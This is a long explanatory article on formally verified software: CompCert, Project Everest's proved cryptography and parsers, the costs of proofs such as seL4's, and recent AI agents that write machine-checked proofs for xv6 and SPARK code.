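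Rideau and Leroy extended the idea to the whole pass in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*. Their checker works backwards through the code and collects equations between variables, registers and stack slots. In the example, x must equal R1 at the end. Before the third line, b must equal R1. Before the second line, a must equal R2 and x must equal R1. Before the first line, only x = R1 remains, which is true if x arrives in R1, so the checker accepts the code.

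Suppose the allocator wrongly puts a in R1 too. Before the second line, both a and x would have to equal R1, but the first line has overwritten R1 without changing x. The checker rejects the code, which would have computed 10 instead of 9. CompCert has checked register allocation this way since version 2.0, released in 2013.

The drawback is that compilation may fail. A bug in the allocator can stop a valid program from compiling, and a checker may reject a correct translation because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. In critical software an error message is much less harmful than wrong code, so this trade-off is usually worthwhile. The seL4 team makes a similar one when it checks GCC's output, although its check relies on unverified solvers.

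### What users still have to trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where CompCert could still produce wrong code. None of the errors it discusses was in the proved parts.

One risk is that CompCert's model of C may not match the official standard, which is in English, because the developers wrote their mathematical version by hand. Blazy describes an interpreter that runs programs according to this version, so people can compare the results with what they expect. Some steps that turn a text file into a CompCert C program are also unproved, though most of the parser and the type checker have proofs. Other projects may also model C differently. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser, who gave this as a reason not to compile seL4 with CompCert, since nobody can be certain that CompCert's assumptions about C agree with those of seL4's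 Isabelle proofs.

CompCert itself has to be compiled. A tool called the extractor translates its Rocq functions into OCaml, which the OCaml compiler then compiles. Users therefore have to trust the extractor, the OCaml compiler and Rocq's core. Researchers have found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that someone would accidentally prove a false theorem about a compiler and not notice. They know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code.

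Calls to unproved OCaml code, such as the register allocator, carry a subtler risk because Rocq treats each of these programs as a mathematical function, which always gives the same result for the same input. An OCaml program can give different results for the same input, for example by keeping a counter and returning its value. One could then prove in Rocq that two calls give equal results, even though they differ when the program runs. The allocator keeps a few variables between calls. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this could cause wrong code, but they do not think it is obviously impossible.

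The model of the processor is also simpler than a real processor. In the model, a pointer is a block of memory and a position inside it, while on a real processor it is a number. The model does not specify what the upper half of a 64-bit register contains when the register holds a 32-bit value, so the developers have to follow each platform's conventions without a proof that they have done so consistently. Requests for memory also always succeed in the model, so a proved optimisation could delete a program's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

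The theorem covers compilation only as far as CompCert's internal form of assembly language. Some operations in this form, such as copying a block of memory, are not single processor instructions, so unproved code expands them and prints the result as text. A standard assembler and linker then build the final program. AbsInt sells a checker called Valex that compares this program with CompCert's assembly code, but only for some processors.

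Academic work on the trusted base has concentrated on the extractor and the calls to OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé think that testing the assembly model and the platform conventions against real hardware would improve reliability more. Most of the errors they found were in the final expansion and printing of instructions, which supports their view.

### Where CompCert is in use

In early 2026, CompCert qualified for use on a new onboard computer for the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler as evidence under DO-178C, the main standard for such software. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests on the compiled code.

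The nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert in TXS Core, its platform for control systems in power plants. *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026) describes how engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, a generator turns it into C, and CompCert compiles the result. A separate program checks that the generated C contains the same blocks and signals as the diagram, and that each block runs before those that need its output. The step from diagram to C therefore uses translation validation too.

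The generated code often contains thousands of simple assignments in a row, for which CompCert's output was about twice as large as GCC's and took about twice as long to run. Bérard extended a research version of CompCert with an optimisation that merges neighbouring copies, and proved the optimisation correct in Rocq. In tests on code from a reactor protection system, it brought CompCert level with GCC on these sections. It also replaces the complicated, unproved expansion of memory copies with a much simpler one, which makes the trusted base smaller.

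## How did Project Everest get proved code into Firefox, Linux and Windows?

Project Everest aimed to replace individual parts of existing software with proved ones, so that users would not have to change their kernel or compiler. Microsoft Research started it in 2016 and worked with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The project targeted the software behind HTTPS, the protocol that browsers use to connect securely to websites. Serious bugs had recently turned up in this software, including Heartbleed, which let attackers read secrets from a server's memory.

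HTTPS relies on a protocol called TLS, which has two main parts. In the handshake, the browser and the server agree on secret keys, and the server proves its identity. The record layer then uses the keys to protect the data they exchange. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) describes what the team planned and how far it got.

| Planned in 2016 | Result |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic algorithms in C and assembly | Proved and widely used |
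| Certificates, which link a website's name to its key | Data format proved unambiguous, but a parser only in OCaml, not C |
| TLS record layer | Proved |
| TLS handshake | Working code, with a security proof only on paper |
| HTTPS itself, including the handling of cookies | Not attempted |

The team also did work it had not planned. It verified the record layer of QUIC, a newer protocol related to TLS, and built a tool that now generates parsers for Windows.

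### Specifying Poly1305

The project's main cryptographic library is HACL*. Its developers wrote it in F*, a language for programs, specifications and proofs that sends most of its logical claims to the SMT solver Z3. Poly1305, one of the algorithms in HACL*, is a good example of how they worked. It computes a 16-byte tag from a message and a secret key. The sender attaches the tag, and the receiver recomputes it with the same key. If the tags differ, someone has altered the message.

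Poly1305 cuts the message into blocks of 16 bytes, appends a byte with the value 1 to each, and reads the results as whole numbers m₁, m₂, …, mₙ. The key supplies two secret numbers, r and s. Then

tag = ((m₁rⁿ + m₂rⁿ⁻¹ + … + mₙr) mod (2¹³⁰ − 5) + s) mod 2¹²⁸,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. A program does not need to compute the powers of r separately. It starts from 0 and, for each block, adds the block and multiplies by r. With two blocks this gives (m₁r + m₂)r, which equals m₁r² + m₂r. Most of the work is therefore addition and multiplication modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5.

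Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *HACL∗*, specify this arithmetic in six lines of F*. The two that matter most say

add(a, b) = (a + b) mod (2¹³⁰ − 5)
multiply(a, b) = (a × b) mod (2¹³⁰ − 5).

These are mathematical integers with no size limit, like those in Bentley's proof of binary search. Here they appear only in the specification, and the proof has to show that code using the machine's integers gives the same results.

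The whole specification of Poly1305 takes 45 lines, so an expert can compare it with the published standard by eye. F* can also run specifications, and the team tested them on the worked examples in the standards. Careful reading is still necessary because those examples don't cover every case. The usual ones for the algorithm SHA-256 omit certain message lengths, such as 55 bytes, that would expose some mistakes.

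### Splitting a number into limbs

The developers wrote the code itself in Low*, a part of F* that is limited to things with a direct equivalent in C, such as arrays and fixed-size integers. A 130-bit number does not fit into a 64-bit machine word, so the code spreads it over three words, called limbs, of 44, 44 and 42 bits. The limbs x₀, x₁ and x₂ represent the number

x₀ + 2⁴⁴x₁ + 2⁸⁸x₂.

Limbs work like decimal digits, except that each has spare room in its word. To add two numbers, the program adds their matching limbs and leaves the carrying for later. This is like adding 7 and 5 in the units column and leaving 12 there. Carrying is slow, so delaying it saves time.

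If the sum of two limbs doesn't fit in 64 bits, it wraps around, as the sum in binary search did, and the resulting number is too small. The Low* function for addition therefore has preconditions: both arrays must be valid memory, they must not overlap, and the sum of each pair of limbs must fit. Its postcondition is that the new limbs represent add(a, b), as defined in the specification, and that the function changed no other memory.

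A programmer who calls this function has to prove its preconditions. If earlier additions might have filled up a limb, the proof fails until the programmer inserts a carry.

### A carry error that tests would miss

Carrying is easy to get wrong. If the top limb grows beyond 42 bits, the extra bits count multiples of 2¹³⁰. Because 2¹³⁰ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 2¹³⁰ − 5, the program can remove the extra bits and add five times that count to the lowest limb. In the following example, the count is exactly one.

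| Step | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2⁴⁴ − 1 | 7 | 2⁴² |
| Clear the top limb and add 5 to the lowest | 2⁴⁴ + 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Carry from the lowest limb to the middle one | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the programmer assumes that the lowest limb still fits in 44 bits after the second step, and keeps only those bits. The limbs are then 4, 7 and 0. The number is too small by 2⁴⁴, so the tag will almost certainly be wrong.

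When the excess is one, this mistake matters only if the lowest limb has one of its five largest possible values. With random data, that happens about once in 3.5 trillion cases, so random tests would be very unlikely to find the mistake. A proof has to show that carrying never changes the number modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5, and it cannot succeed for the faulty program because the claim is false.

Such errors occur in practice. Zinzindohoué and colleagues cite two carry bugs reported in 2016 in the Poly1305 code of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. They describe carry bugs as the leading cause of wrong results in OpenSSL's cryptographic code. Even rare errors in cryptographic code are dangerous, because an attacker can search for the inputs that trigger them. Other researchers had already shown that a harmless-looking arithmetic bug in a related kind of algorithm could reveal a long-term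 private key.

A proof can also show that a carry is unnecessary. The HACL* version of Curve25519, an algorithm two parties use to agree on a secret key, follows a well-known C program by Adam Langley. The team found an unnecessary carry in each multiplication in his program, removed it, proved the result correct, and gained about 2% in speed. Langley had tried to prove his own code correct in 2014, after finding that it skipped a necessary step, but gave up when the tools of the time could not handle even modular addition.

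### Keeping secrets out of the timing

A program could save time by carrying only when a limb is too full. Its running time would then depend on the secret numbers in the limbs, so an attacker could learn something about them by timing the program.

HACL* prevents this by giving secret integers their own type. The code may add and multiply them, but it may not branch on them, use them as array indices, or divide them, since on most processors division takes longer for some numbers than others. F* rejects any program that breaks these rules. To compare two secrets, the code calls a function that returns a word of all ones if they are equal and all zeros if they are not. It can then use this word to select a value by arithmetic, without a branch.

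The team proved on paper that if two runs of a program that follows the rules differ only in their secrets, they take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. This theorem covers two of the main causes of timing differences, but not running time itself, power consumption, or processors on which multiplication takes a variable time. An ordinary C compiler could also put a secret-dependent branch back in, a problem that CT-CompCert addresses.

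### From Low* to C

A tool called KaRaMeL (originally KreMLin) removes the proofs and translates the Low* code into C. It keeps the programmer's names and produces readable code. The developers could also write and prove some code once and reuse it. For example, Poly1305, Curve25519 and the signature algorithm Ed25519 share much of their arithmetic on large numbers, and the tools produce a specialised C version for each.

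The trusted base is larger than CompCert's. The team proved on paper that a simplified form of the translation is correct, but KaRaMeL itself is an unproved OCaml program. Users also have to trust Z3, the C compiler and F*, which has no small core to check its proofs. Ahman and colleagues chose this larger base because automation let them prove far more code. They later found bugs in both F* and KaRaMeL.

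Compiling HACL* with CompCert would remove the C compiler from the list. But in the 2017 tests, Curve25519 took more than six times as long with CompCert as with GCC, mainly because CompCert did not support 128-bit integers.

### Matching the speed of assembly

The team expected few companies to accept slower cryptography in exchange for a proof. The table shows measurements by Zinzindohoué and colleagues on an Intel processor, in cycles per byte of data (lower is better).

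| Algorithm | HACL*, in C | OpenSSL, in C | OpenSSL, in assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 0.67 |
| SHA-256 | 13.43 | 16.11 | 7.77 |
| ChaCha20 (encryption) | 6.37 | 7.84 | 1.24 |

HACL* was about as fast as the unproved C code, or faster, but assembly code was much faster than both. A version of ChaCha20 that used special processor instructions from C took 2.87 cycles, still more than twice as many as the assembly version.

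The Project Everest team developed Vale, a language for writing assembly code and proving it correct. The programmer writes instructions along with preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and Vale turns them into F* code. F* then checks them against a mathematical model of the processor. That model must be correct, and so must the short program that prints the final instructions. Vale itself doesn't need to be trusted, because a mistake in it would only make a proof fail.

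To catch timing leaks, the team wrote a program, which they proved correct, that tracks which registers and memory locations may contain secrets. It rejects assembly code that branches on a secret or uses one as a memory address. When the team ran it on code copied from OpenSSL, they found that the code left data derived from secrets in memory after it finished.

The hardest case was AES-GCM, which protects over 91% of secure web traffic. The team's own assembly version was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's, so they set out to prove OpenSSL's version correct instead. That version works on six blocks at once and mixes the instructions for encryption with those for authentication to keep every part of the processor busy. One team member spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a rare case, then found an invariant that proved it correct. The proved version is at least as fast as the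 original.

EverCrypt combines the C code from HACL* with the assembly code from Vale. Microsoft Research's *EverCrypt cryptographic provider offers developers greater security assurances* explains that both kinds of code meet the same specifications. EverCrypt can therefore check which instructions a processor supports and choose the fastest version without changing the guarantee.

### Parsers for Windows

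Parsers, which turn the bytes of a message into fields that a program can use, are a common source of security bugs. For example, an attacker might send a 50-byte message that gives its length as 5,000 bytes, and a program that doesn't check this would read far past the end of the message.

The team built EverParse to generate proved parsers for TLS. They proved the correctness of a set of small parsing functions and the ways of combining them, so a parser built from them needs no new proof by hand. In 2018 Barry Bond, an engineer on the project, noticed that such parsers could also protect the Windows kernel. The team and the Windows engineers then designed 3D, a language for C programmers to describe message formats. A description lists the fields, the values each may have, and how one field determines the length of another.

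The first big use was in Hyper-V, in the code that handles network traffic for virtual machines. An attacker who controls one of those machines can change a message while the host is reading it. The parser might check that the length is 50, then read the length again after the attacker has changed it to 5,000. Microsoft required a guarantee against this before deployment, so the team extended the proofs to show that the parser never reads the same part of a message twice.

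About 5,000 lines of 3D, many of them comments, produce around 30,000 lines of C parsers for more than a hundred kinds of message in four protocols. Since 2021, these parsers have checked the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves the virtual network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Ahman and colleagues report no incidents in five years.

These formats had no published standard, so the engineers had to work out each one from the existing code, then run the old and new parsers on many messages and compare the results. They called this "specification archaeology". The comparison was necessary because the proof shows only that a parser matches its 3D description, not that the description matches what other software was sending.

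### Why developers adopted the code

Firefox was the first major user. Its developer, Mozilla, announced in 2017 that Firefox 57 would include Curve25519 from HACL*. Mozilla called the new code almost 20% faster than the old, but the rates it gave, 19,500 operations per second against 15,100, are a gain of 29%. Firefox's cryptographic library, NSS, now takes about 17 algorithms from HACL*. The Linux kernel uses EverCrypt's Curve25519 in WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. Python adopted the project's hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, after a security flaw in its earlier code. It later added all the variants of HMAC, a method for authenticating messages.

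Each of these projects took only the parts it wanted. Developers could copy a few files into their own code instead of depending on an entire new library. Published standards also helped. Two correct implementations of Poly1305 give the same tag for the same message and key, so one can replace the other.

The standards do not specify how a program should call the code, however, and working that out took extra effort. For a while HACL* had four different conventions for reporting errors. Its developers had also not fully modelled what happens when the computer runs out of memory. Python needed the code to handle that case, so they revised both the code and the proofs. Programs that call HACL* are mostly unproved and might break its preconditions, so the library checks many of those preconditions as it runs.

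Readable C code mattered because engineers wanted to review it and be able to repair it if the researchers moved on. In *Shipping (some) HACL* (2018), an engineer who worked on the integration recalls that the first C code from KaRaMeL was not good enough and that the tool had to improve before its output could go into NSS. Even then, reviewers accepted some generated code that they would have rejected if a person had written it. NSS also had to run on systems that the researchers had not tested, and problems came up on BSD and Solaris. The automatic build for NSS reran the proofs after every change and confirmed that nobody had edited the C code by hand.

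Most users would adopt the proved code only if it was fast enough. The Windows teams allowed the new parsers to reduce network throughput by at most 2%, and the parsers met this limit. Some were faster than the code they replaced, because they read messages in place instead of copying them.

EverCrypt can automatically choose the fastest version of an algorithm, but no outside user has asked for this feature, because most already had their own code for it, which recognised more processors. Ahman and colleagues also think some engineers would have preferred proofs about code in a language they already used. Microsoft is now taking that approach with SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, developers write new algorithms in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, and a tool translates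 the code into Lean for the proofs.

### The unfinished handshake

Besides functional correctness, the team proved that their code for the TLS and QUIC record layers keeps data secret and unaltered, as long as the underlying cryptographic algorithms are secure. They wanted to prove the same for the handshake.

The most difficult part was the key schedule, the series of computations that turns the initial shared secrets into the keys for a session. In TLS 1.3, some of the information that distinguishes sessions enters only near the end. Several sessions may therefore share the same intermediate keys, so a proof cannot treat each session separately. The team wrote a detailed proof on paper that the final keys are secure if at least one of the secrets used to compute them is secure.

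They never managed to connect this proof to their code. They had planned to do it in one step, with a single proof covering both the cryptographic argument and the details of memory. This required expertise in the protocol, the low-level code, F* and cryptographic proofs, and nobody on the team had all four. Ahman and colleagues now think that a simpler model between the code and the security argument might have helped, like the executable specification between seL4's C code and its abstract specification. The pandemic then made it harder to work together, and in 2020 the F* developers turned to the Windows parsers.

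The handshake work was still useful. Early versions of Microsoft's QUIC software ran the unproved handshake code. While TLS 1.3 was a draft, the team's analysis also led to a change that stops attackers from tricking both sides into using an older, weaker version of the protocol.

In *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust*, Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues (2025) took up the problem again with Bert13, a new Rust implementation of TLS 1.3. They translated the code into the languages of three tools. In F*, they proved that the code does not crash and parses messages correctly. With ProVerif, which analyses protocols automatically, they proved that an attacker cannot impersonate the server or read the data. In SSProve, which runs inside Rocq, they proved the security of the key schedule, following the Everest team's pen-and-paper proof.

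The three results do not combine into a single theorem. ProVerif assumes perfect encryption, meaning that nobody can learn anything without the key, whereas SSProve works with the probability that an attacker succeeds. Anyone relying on all three has to judge whether they fit together. Ahman and colleagues regard Bert13 as, in a sense, the proved implementation they originally wanted. They also question whether a single theorem would help users enough in practice to justify the effort.

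*A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, a chapter of an online F* textbook, describes how AI agents have since written and proved another TLS implementation in about two weeks, for around $3,000 in model usage. It supports one common configuration of TLS 1.3 and can exchange data with OpenSSL. The agents also wrote the specification, which runs to a few thousand lines, and people have to decide whether it describes TLS correctly. As a check, the agents proved that a client and a server that have seen the same handshake messages end up with the same keys. This theorem does not cover an attacker who alters the messages in transit, and the proofs do not establish that the keys stay secret.

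## What did the proofs cost, and how far has AI cut the cost?

The AI-written TLS implementation took about two weeks. The proof that seL4's C code meets its specification took 11 or 12 person-years (a person-year is one person working full-time for a year). The two projects proved different things about different programs, so the ratio of these figures is a poor measure of how much AI has saved. Better comparisons appeared during 2026, but they depend on what the older figures count.

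### What the published figures count

People usually say that seL4's proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for a kernel of about 8,500 lines. Heiser complains on his blog, microkerneldude, that both numbers are misleading. The 20 person-years include work on proof libraries that other projects can reuse, such as one for fixed-size machine words, and only 11 went into the kernel's own proof. People wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines, and tools generated the rest. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, but Heiser's account is more specific and comes from the team's 2009 paper.

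Larger totals cover more activities. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives 25 person-years, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, and attributes about 12 of them to the kernel proof. Trustworthy Systems also gives 25, for design, documentation, code and proof together. A total of 31 person-years also circulates, but none of these accounts explains it. Someone may have added the kernel's 11 to a total of 20 that already included it, or counted the later proofs about security and machine code.

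| Figure for seL4 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 11 or 12 person-years | The proof of this particular kernel |
| 20 person-years | That proof, plus reusable tools and libraries |
| 25 person-years | The whole project, including design, code and abandoned work |
| 8 to 10 person-years | Klein's estimate for the same team to prove a similar kernel again |
| 165,000 lines | Proof that people wrote |
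| 200,000 lines | All proof files in 2009, including generated ones |
| 500,000 lines | All proof files related to seL4 in 2015 |

Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert took about three person-years of work. Later accounts give six, probably because the developers kept extending the compiler and its proof.

The labor that went into Project Everest is harder to estimate. Ahman and colleagues recall that 25 researchers and engineers expressed interest at the start, at different levels of involvement, so multiplying 25 by the five planned years would not give a sound estimate. The project grew to about 1.3 million lines of F*, not counting generated files. HACL*, the largest part that produces running code, has about 245,000 lines of F* and Vale for 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another count, of F* and C only, gives 212,000 and 101,000 lines, and in both counts the ratio of verified source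 to running code is about two to one.

### Why lines of proof per line of code mean little

seL4 has about 19 lines of proof for each line of code, so by this measure HACL* looks almost ten times cheaper. But HACL*'s source lines include the program and the specification as well as the proof, whereas seL4's 165,000 lines come on top of its C code. HACL*'s tools also turn one piece of generic code into many specialised C versions. In an extreme case that Ahman and colleagues describe, a project called Noise* covered a family of 59 key-exchange protocols in about 40,000 lines, from which its tools could generate more than 3 million lines of C. The ratio improves every time someone generates another version, even though nobody has proved anything new.

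Heiser's more basic objection is that the ratio doesn't account for the specification. Each condition added to the sorting function's specification lengthens the proof but not the code, so a project can improve its ratio by proving less.

The ratio of proof to code is also a fair comparison only if proofs grow in proportion to code. Matichuk and colleagues (2015), whose result Heiser reports, found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. Heiser finds this intuitive because proving that a piece of code preserves an invariant requires considering all the state that could affect the invariant and all the other code that could change that state, and both grow with the system.

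Heiser collected figures for six systems and left two of them unnamed. Sizes are in thousands of lines. The last column is the size of the proof divided by the square of the size of the specification. This ratio would be the same in every row if the rule held exactly and every team were equally efficient.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
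| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS (kernel) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM (virtual machines) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad (applications) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Anonymous Rust system 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Anonymous Rust system 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

seL4 has the worst ratio of proof to code. Once the specification is taken into account, it is slightly more economical than SeKVM and far more so than CertiKOS. These three teams wrote their proofs in a proof assistant, while the other three relied on SMT solvers. Solvers seem to save work, as one would expect, although the smaller Rust system doesn't fit the pattern. Heiser suspects that fixed costs dominate in such a small project.

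### What makes a proof expensive

The square rule suggests a way to save money. If the cost of a proof is proportional to S², where S is the size of the specification, then splitting the system into k independent modules of equal size gives a total proportional to

k × (S/k)² = S²/k.

Splitting a large system into ten modules would cut the proof effort to a tenth, not counting the work of proving that the modules fit together. CompCert comes close to this ideal, since each pass has its own proof and depends on neighbouring passes only through the language between them. Heiser half-seriously defines a microkernel as what remains after all the easy parts are removed, and seL4 does not come close to the ideal because nearly every part of the kernel can affect every other part.

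Pointers also add a lot of proof work. A library for doubly linked lists in Low* took one member of the Everest team more than six months. Most of HACL* works on arrays of integers, which are much easier to reason about.

Proof effort also depends on the programming language. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimates that verifying seL4 only down to its executable specification, and not to C, would have saved about a third of the proof effort. Heiser's group therefore developed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C together with a proof that the C is correct. For two operations of a file system written in Cogent, the proof took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the file system was more modular than a kernel and the two operations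 had only 300 and 200 lines.

### A specification ten times as large as seL4's

seL4's abstract specification has about 4,900 lines. For one of 49,000 lines, the square rule predicts a proof 100 times as long, or 16.5 million lines. If effort grows in step with the length of the proof, 11 person-years become 1,100, which is 220 people working for five years. Klein's prices imply about $250,000 per person-year, so the bill would be around $270 million. If the larger system consisted of ten independent parts, each as complex as seL4, the estimate would fall to 110 person-years plus the cost of joining the parts.

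Very little data supports any of these numbers. Matichuk and colleagues studied only proofs written in proof assistants. Heiser's table has three systems of that kind, and CertiKOS needed seven times as much proof as seL4 relative to the square of its specification size. seL4's specification is the largest in the table, and the prediction extrapolates to ten times that size. Heiser drew quadratic curves through his points but didn't claim that they predict anything. The rule is a good reason to expect trouble with large, tangled systems, but it can't be used to set a budget. It also doesn't measure the cost of each line of proof, which AI has changed.

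### The price beside conventional methods

High-assurance software was already expensive without proofs of correctness. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, requires only a semi-formal model of the design at its second-highest level, EAL6, and no proof about the code. A product at that level costs $1,000 per line by a common rule of thumb. Klein calculated that verifying seL4 cost about $700 per line counting all 25 person-years, or less than $350 counting only the 12 spent on the kernel, and that a repeat would cost perhaps $230.

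Klein conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair. Certification mostly concerns security rather than functional correctness, and verification is only part of it. The $1,000 figure is also less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. microkerneldude attributes it to an estimate made around 2006 by Green Hills, a company that sells a competing kernel.

Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, give a cost of $362 per line for seL4's correctness proof and a further $78 for the security proofs. Several of them worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on such kernels, so they had an interest in a low figure. They say the $362 covers only the proof, while Heiser says a cost of "less than $400" covers design, code and proof. Both cite the same 2014 analysis by the seL4 team, so they are probably describing the same figure.

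For ordinary software, the cost of proven code should be compared with the cost of code that has no proof. Heiser compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier microkernel from a similar university group, which cost a third to a half as much. That figure leaves out the years of bug-hunting that follow the release of unproved software. Paying two or three times as much for a proven kernel seems reasonable if it will run in aircraft or medical devices. Few software companies have paid that much, and most would not.

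### Keeping a proof up to date

Developers have to update a proof when the code, the specification or the tools change. F* was changing so quickly in 2017 and 2018 that the HACL* developers stayed on an old version. Ahman and colleagues report that updating the library afterward took nearly a year. The project also used a 2019 version of the solver Z3 until 2024.

Automatic proofs can be unstable. A solver searches for a proof by rules of thumb, and a change that doesn't affect the logic, such as renaming a variable, can send the search in another direction, so that the solver runs out of time on a proof it used to find. Researchers who measured this in several projects found that 2% to 5% of proofs were unstable.

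Ahman and colleagues think the rate of unexplained failures in Everest's finished code is far lower. Their build automatically checks about 600,000 small claims, so even a rate of 0.001% would cause about six such failures per build, and they don't see that many. They achieved this by finding the fragile proofs and spelling them out in more detail. One HACL* interface, which lets a program supply data piece by piece, broke so often that the developers rewrote nearly all of it with manual reasoning about memory. Failures also caused friction within the team, since one person's harmless change could break a colleague's proof.

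Proofs written by hand in a proof assistant are more predictable, but they also break, as Sison's group found when it changed seL4's specification for time protection.

### Can AI reprove seL4?

seL4's theorems make a convenient test for AI, because people have already stated and proved thousands of them. Two groups reported results in early 2026, both with small models that a company could run on its own machines.

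*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved 77.6% of the theorems in three test sets, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic prover, working alone. A model suggests possible next steps, and Isabelle tries them. Other tools discard any step that leads to a claim with a counterexample, since such a claim can't be proved. The search then continues from the most promising position. If it gets stuck, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

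*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that writes each proof in one pass, without feedback from Isabelle. It proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37% with five attempts.

The two percentages are not comparable. He and colleagues took most of their theorems at random from the whole collection, and the rest from three parts of it that the model had not seen in training. Zhang and colleagues took every theorem in ten files, one from each category of seL4 proofs. The project lists most of those files as important. They also gave the model the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, so it did not have to find them. Results varied widely between categories. In the file on the link between the C code and the executable specification, the model proved only 13 of 46 theorems.

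Both percentages also overstate the labour saved, because many theorems are easy and the hard ones take most of the time. He and colleagues proved only about 20% of theorems whose human proof is longer than ten lines. In total, the theorems they proved account for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in their test sets. They also estimate that their tool could save experts 71% of the effort if a person started each proof and the tool finished it. That estimate counts lines rather than hours, and a person may well choose the proof strategy in the opening lines.

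More fundamentally, every theorem in these tests was already known to be true and useful. The original team had to discover which invariants the kernel preserves, and often revised them when a proof failed. The tests don't show whether a model can do the same.

### A Unix kernel in 102 days

Larger general-purpose agents have since done much better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) reports that Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, outperformed systems built specially for theorem proving when given whole lemmas to prove in Rocq.

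Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used such agents on the entire kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system with processes, a file system and a disk driver. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It covers several processor cores running at once, interrupts inside the kernel, and power failures. One theorem states exactly what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, such as "echo hello world".

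| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, plus unproved assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Hand-written or agent-written proof | 165,000 lines, by people | 1.27 million lines, by agents |
| Statement that people must check | 4,900 lines | 4,627 lines, plus a standard processor model of 21,212 lines |
| Work | 11 or 12 person-years | 102 days, two researchers |
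| Level reached | C | Machine code |
| Several cores | No | Yes |

If both researchers had worked all 102 days, the total would be a little under one person-year, less than a tenth of the effort on seL4's kernel proof. They typed 6,058 prompts, most of them short requests to finish a particular proof. In the longer prompts, they chose abstractions or rejected those the agents had proposed. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of code. That excludes the researchers' pay and the rented machines, and a flat-rate subscription may not reflect what the computing cost.

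AI accounts for only part of the difference. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an existing mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and a mature Rocq framework called Iris, neither of which the seL4 team had. Their theorems also don't guarantee that the system will ever respond, or that one process can't learn another's secrets. But xv6 runs on several cores, which makes a proof much harder, and unlike seL4 it was not designed to be easy to verify.

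Heiser wrote in 2025 that he did not expect anyone to verify a system "in a real sense like seL4" at much lower cost soon. The xv6 proof is strong evidence that he was too pessimistic, since xv6 is comparable to seL4 in code size and has more concurrency. It doesn't strictly refute him, because xv6 is a simpler and slower kind of kernel.

The project also supports his case against using the ratio of proof to code as a measure of effort. The xv6 proof has about 190 lines for each line of code, ten times seL4's ratio, yet it took far less human work. An agent later translated the whole proof from Rocq to Lean, which shortened it by about half.

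Maintaining the proof also took little work. Any change to xv6's source code shifts addresses in the compiled kernel, which affects every proof that mentions one. The researchers updated the proof to a new version of the code 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the specification also had to change. The 25 updates they could measure used 1.8% of the project's agent time.

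### Security software at a fraction of the supervision

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. Agents wrote all but 1,800 of those lines, and the automatic prover accepted all 49,280 claims about them. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, gave the agents general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for them.

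Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable work by hand. He bases this on one program, an implementation of the encryption method FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar program and proof. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time he spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. He calls the comparison illustrative only.

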